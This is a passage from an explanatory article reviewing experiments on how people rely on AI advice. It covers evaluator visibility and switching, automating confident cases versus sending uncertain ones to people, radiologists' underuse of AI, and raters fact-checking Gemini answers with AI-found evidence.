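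Workers switched on 30.5% of images when their switching was private and on 26.2% when the evaluator could see it. Accuracy was 79.1% when switching was private and 76.4% when it was visible, even though workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds (10%) longer on their first answers. Being watched did not make them better at choosing when to switch. In Guo and colleagues' terms, it increased the reliance loss and left discrimination about the same.

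All workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the evaluator already knew of their good record made no difference either. Almog's evidence suggests that they feared seeming unsure of their judgment. The fear had some basis, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, with their pay depending on choosing an accurate partner, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

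Laboratory participants usually answer in private, so they may rely on AI more than they would if a manager were watching. But people could rely on AI more at work than in the laboratory if overriding it looks reckless or requires an explanation.

### Automation, assistance or delegation

Since assisted radiologists often did worse than the AI alone, an organisation might do better to divide cases between people and AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a method for deciding which cases to automate and what to show the people who handle the rest. They tested it with online participants who judged whether statements were true or false, with estimates from GPT-4o.

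The method needs one curve, V(*x*), which gives how often people are right after seeing that the AI puts the chance of a statement being true at *x*. If the AI is calibrated, simply following it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Accuracy is therefore highest if the organisation automates a case when

V(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

If people who see an estimate of 95% are right 88% of the time, the AI should decide those cases, because it would be right 95% of the time. People should decide the cases with an estimate of 55% if they are right 70% of the time after seeing it.

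In the experiment, people did worse than the AI whenever it was confident, even though they could see its estimate. The best policy was therefore to automate the confident cases and give the uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's estimate made almost no difference, because an uncertain estimate contains little information. When a person had to decide every case, showing the estimate helped, and a three-level signal worked about as well as an exact probability. In a second experiment, the accuracy of five such policies was within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

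The radiology data lead to a similar division of cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction, if missing a cloudy area in the lungs is costly enough. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's reading costs about $10. These figures are based on how radiologists used the AI in the experiment. If they combined its evidence with their own correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help.

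The two groups underused the AI for different reasons. The fact-checkers gave its estimates about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgment, while the radiologists gave their own judgment about the right weight but gave the AI's estimates too little. Interviewed for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring suggested that radiologists learn how far to trust their own readings by making so many of them. Training that corrects overconfidence might therefore help novices more than experts.

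Better AI reduces the benefit of dividing cases between people and AI. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best policy still sent some statements to people, but it was negligibly more accurate than automating everything. This calculation assumes that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they had to the old one's.

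### Helping people who check AI answers

Companies also pay people to check what AI systems write. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this work at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from answers by its Gemini models. Online raters and an AI that could search the web each judged whether the sentences were accurate. The researchers used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the raters' majority verdict otherwise.

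| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, raters otherwise | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, raters with evidence otherwise | 91.3% |

The rule helped more than it did in Xu and colleagues' study because raters were more accurate than the AI where it was unsure. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain on new sentences may be a little smaller.

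They also tried nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. The only kind that helped overall was showing just the web pages and quotations the AI had found, which raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. As with the court papers, people did well when they could check the evidence themselves.

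Practice changed this result. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped, and the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3% in the table, because the raters who saw evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round, the same rule reached 90.3% with unaided raters.

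### What remains untested at work

None of these workplace studies used an AI trained, like the one in WoofNette, to be most accurate where people are unsure. Professionals may be unsure about different cases from the ones online workers disagree on.

The X-ray experiment did not test whether confidence displays help or hurt radiologists' performance, because it always presented the AI's advice as probabilities rather than plain answers. None of these studies randomly assigned some professionals to receive regular feedback on the AI's mistakes, which would be needed to tell whether the hospital's radiologists were learning or just checking less.

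Almog's workers risked losing a $20 job. A doctor who could be sued for overriding an AI, or for following it, has much more at stake, and these experiments did not test how that affects reliance. Moehring has proposed training AI systems to focus on information that professionals tend to overlook. Such advice would repeat less of what a radiologist has already seen, so double counting would do less harm, but he and his colleagues have not yet tested this.
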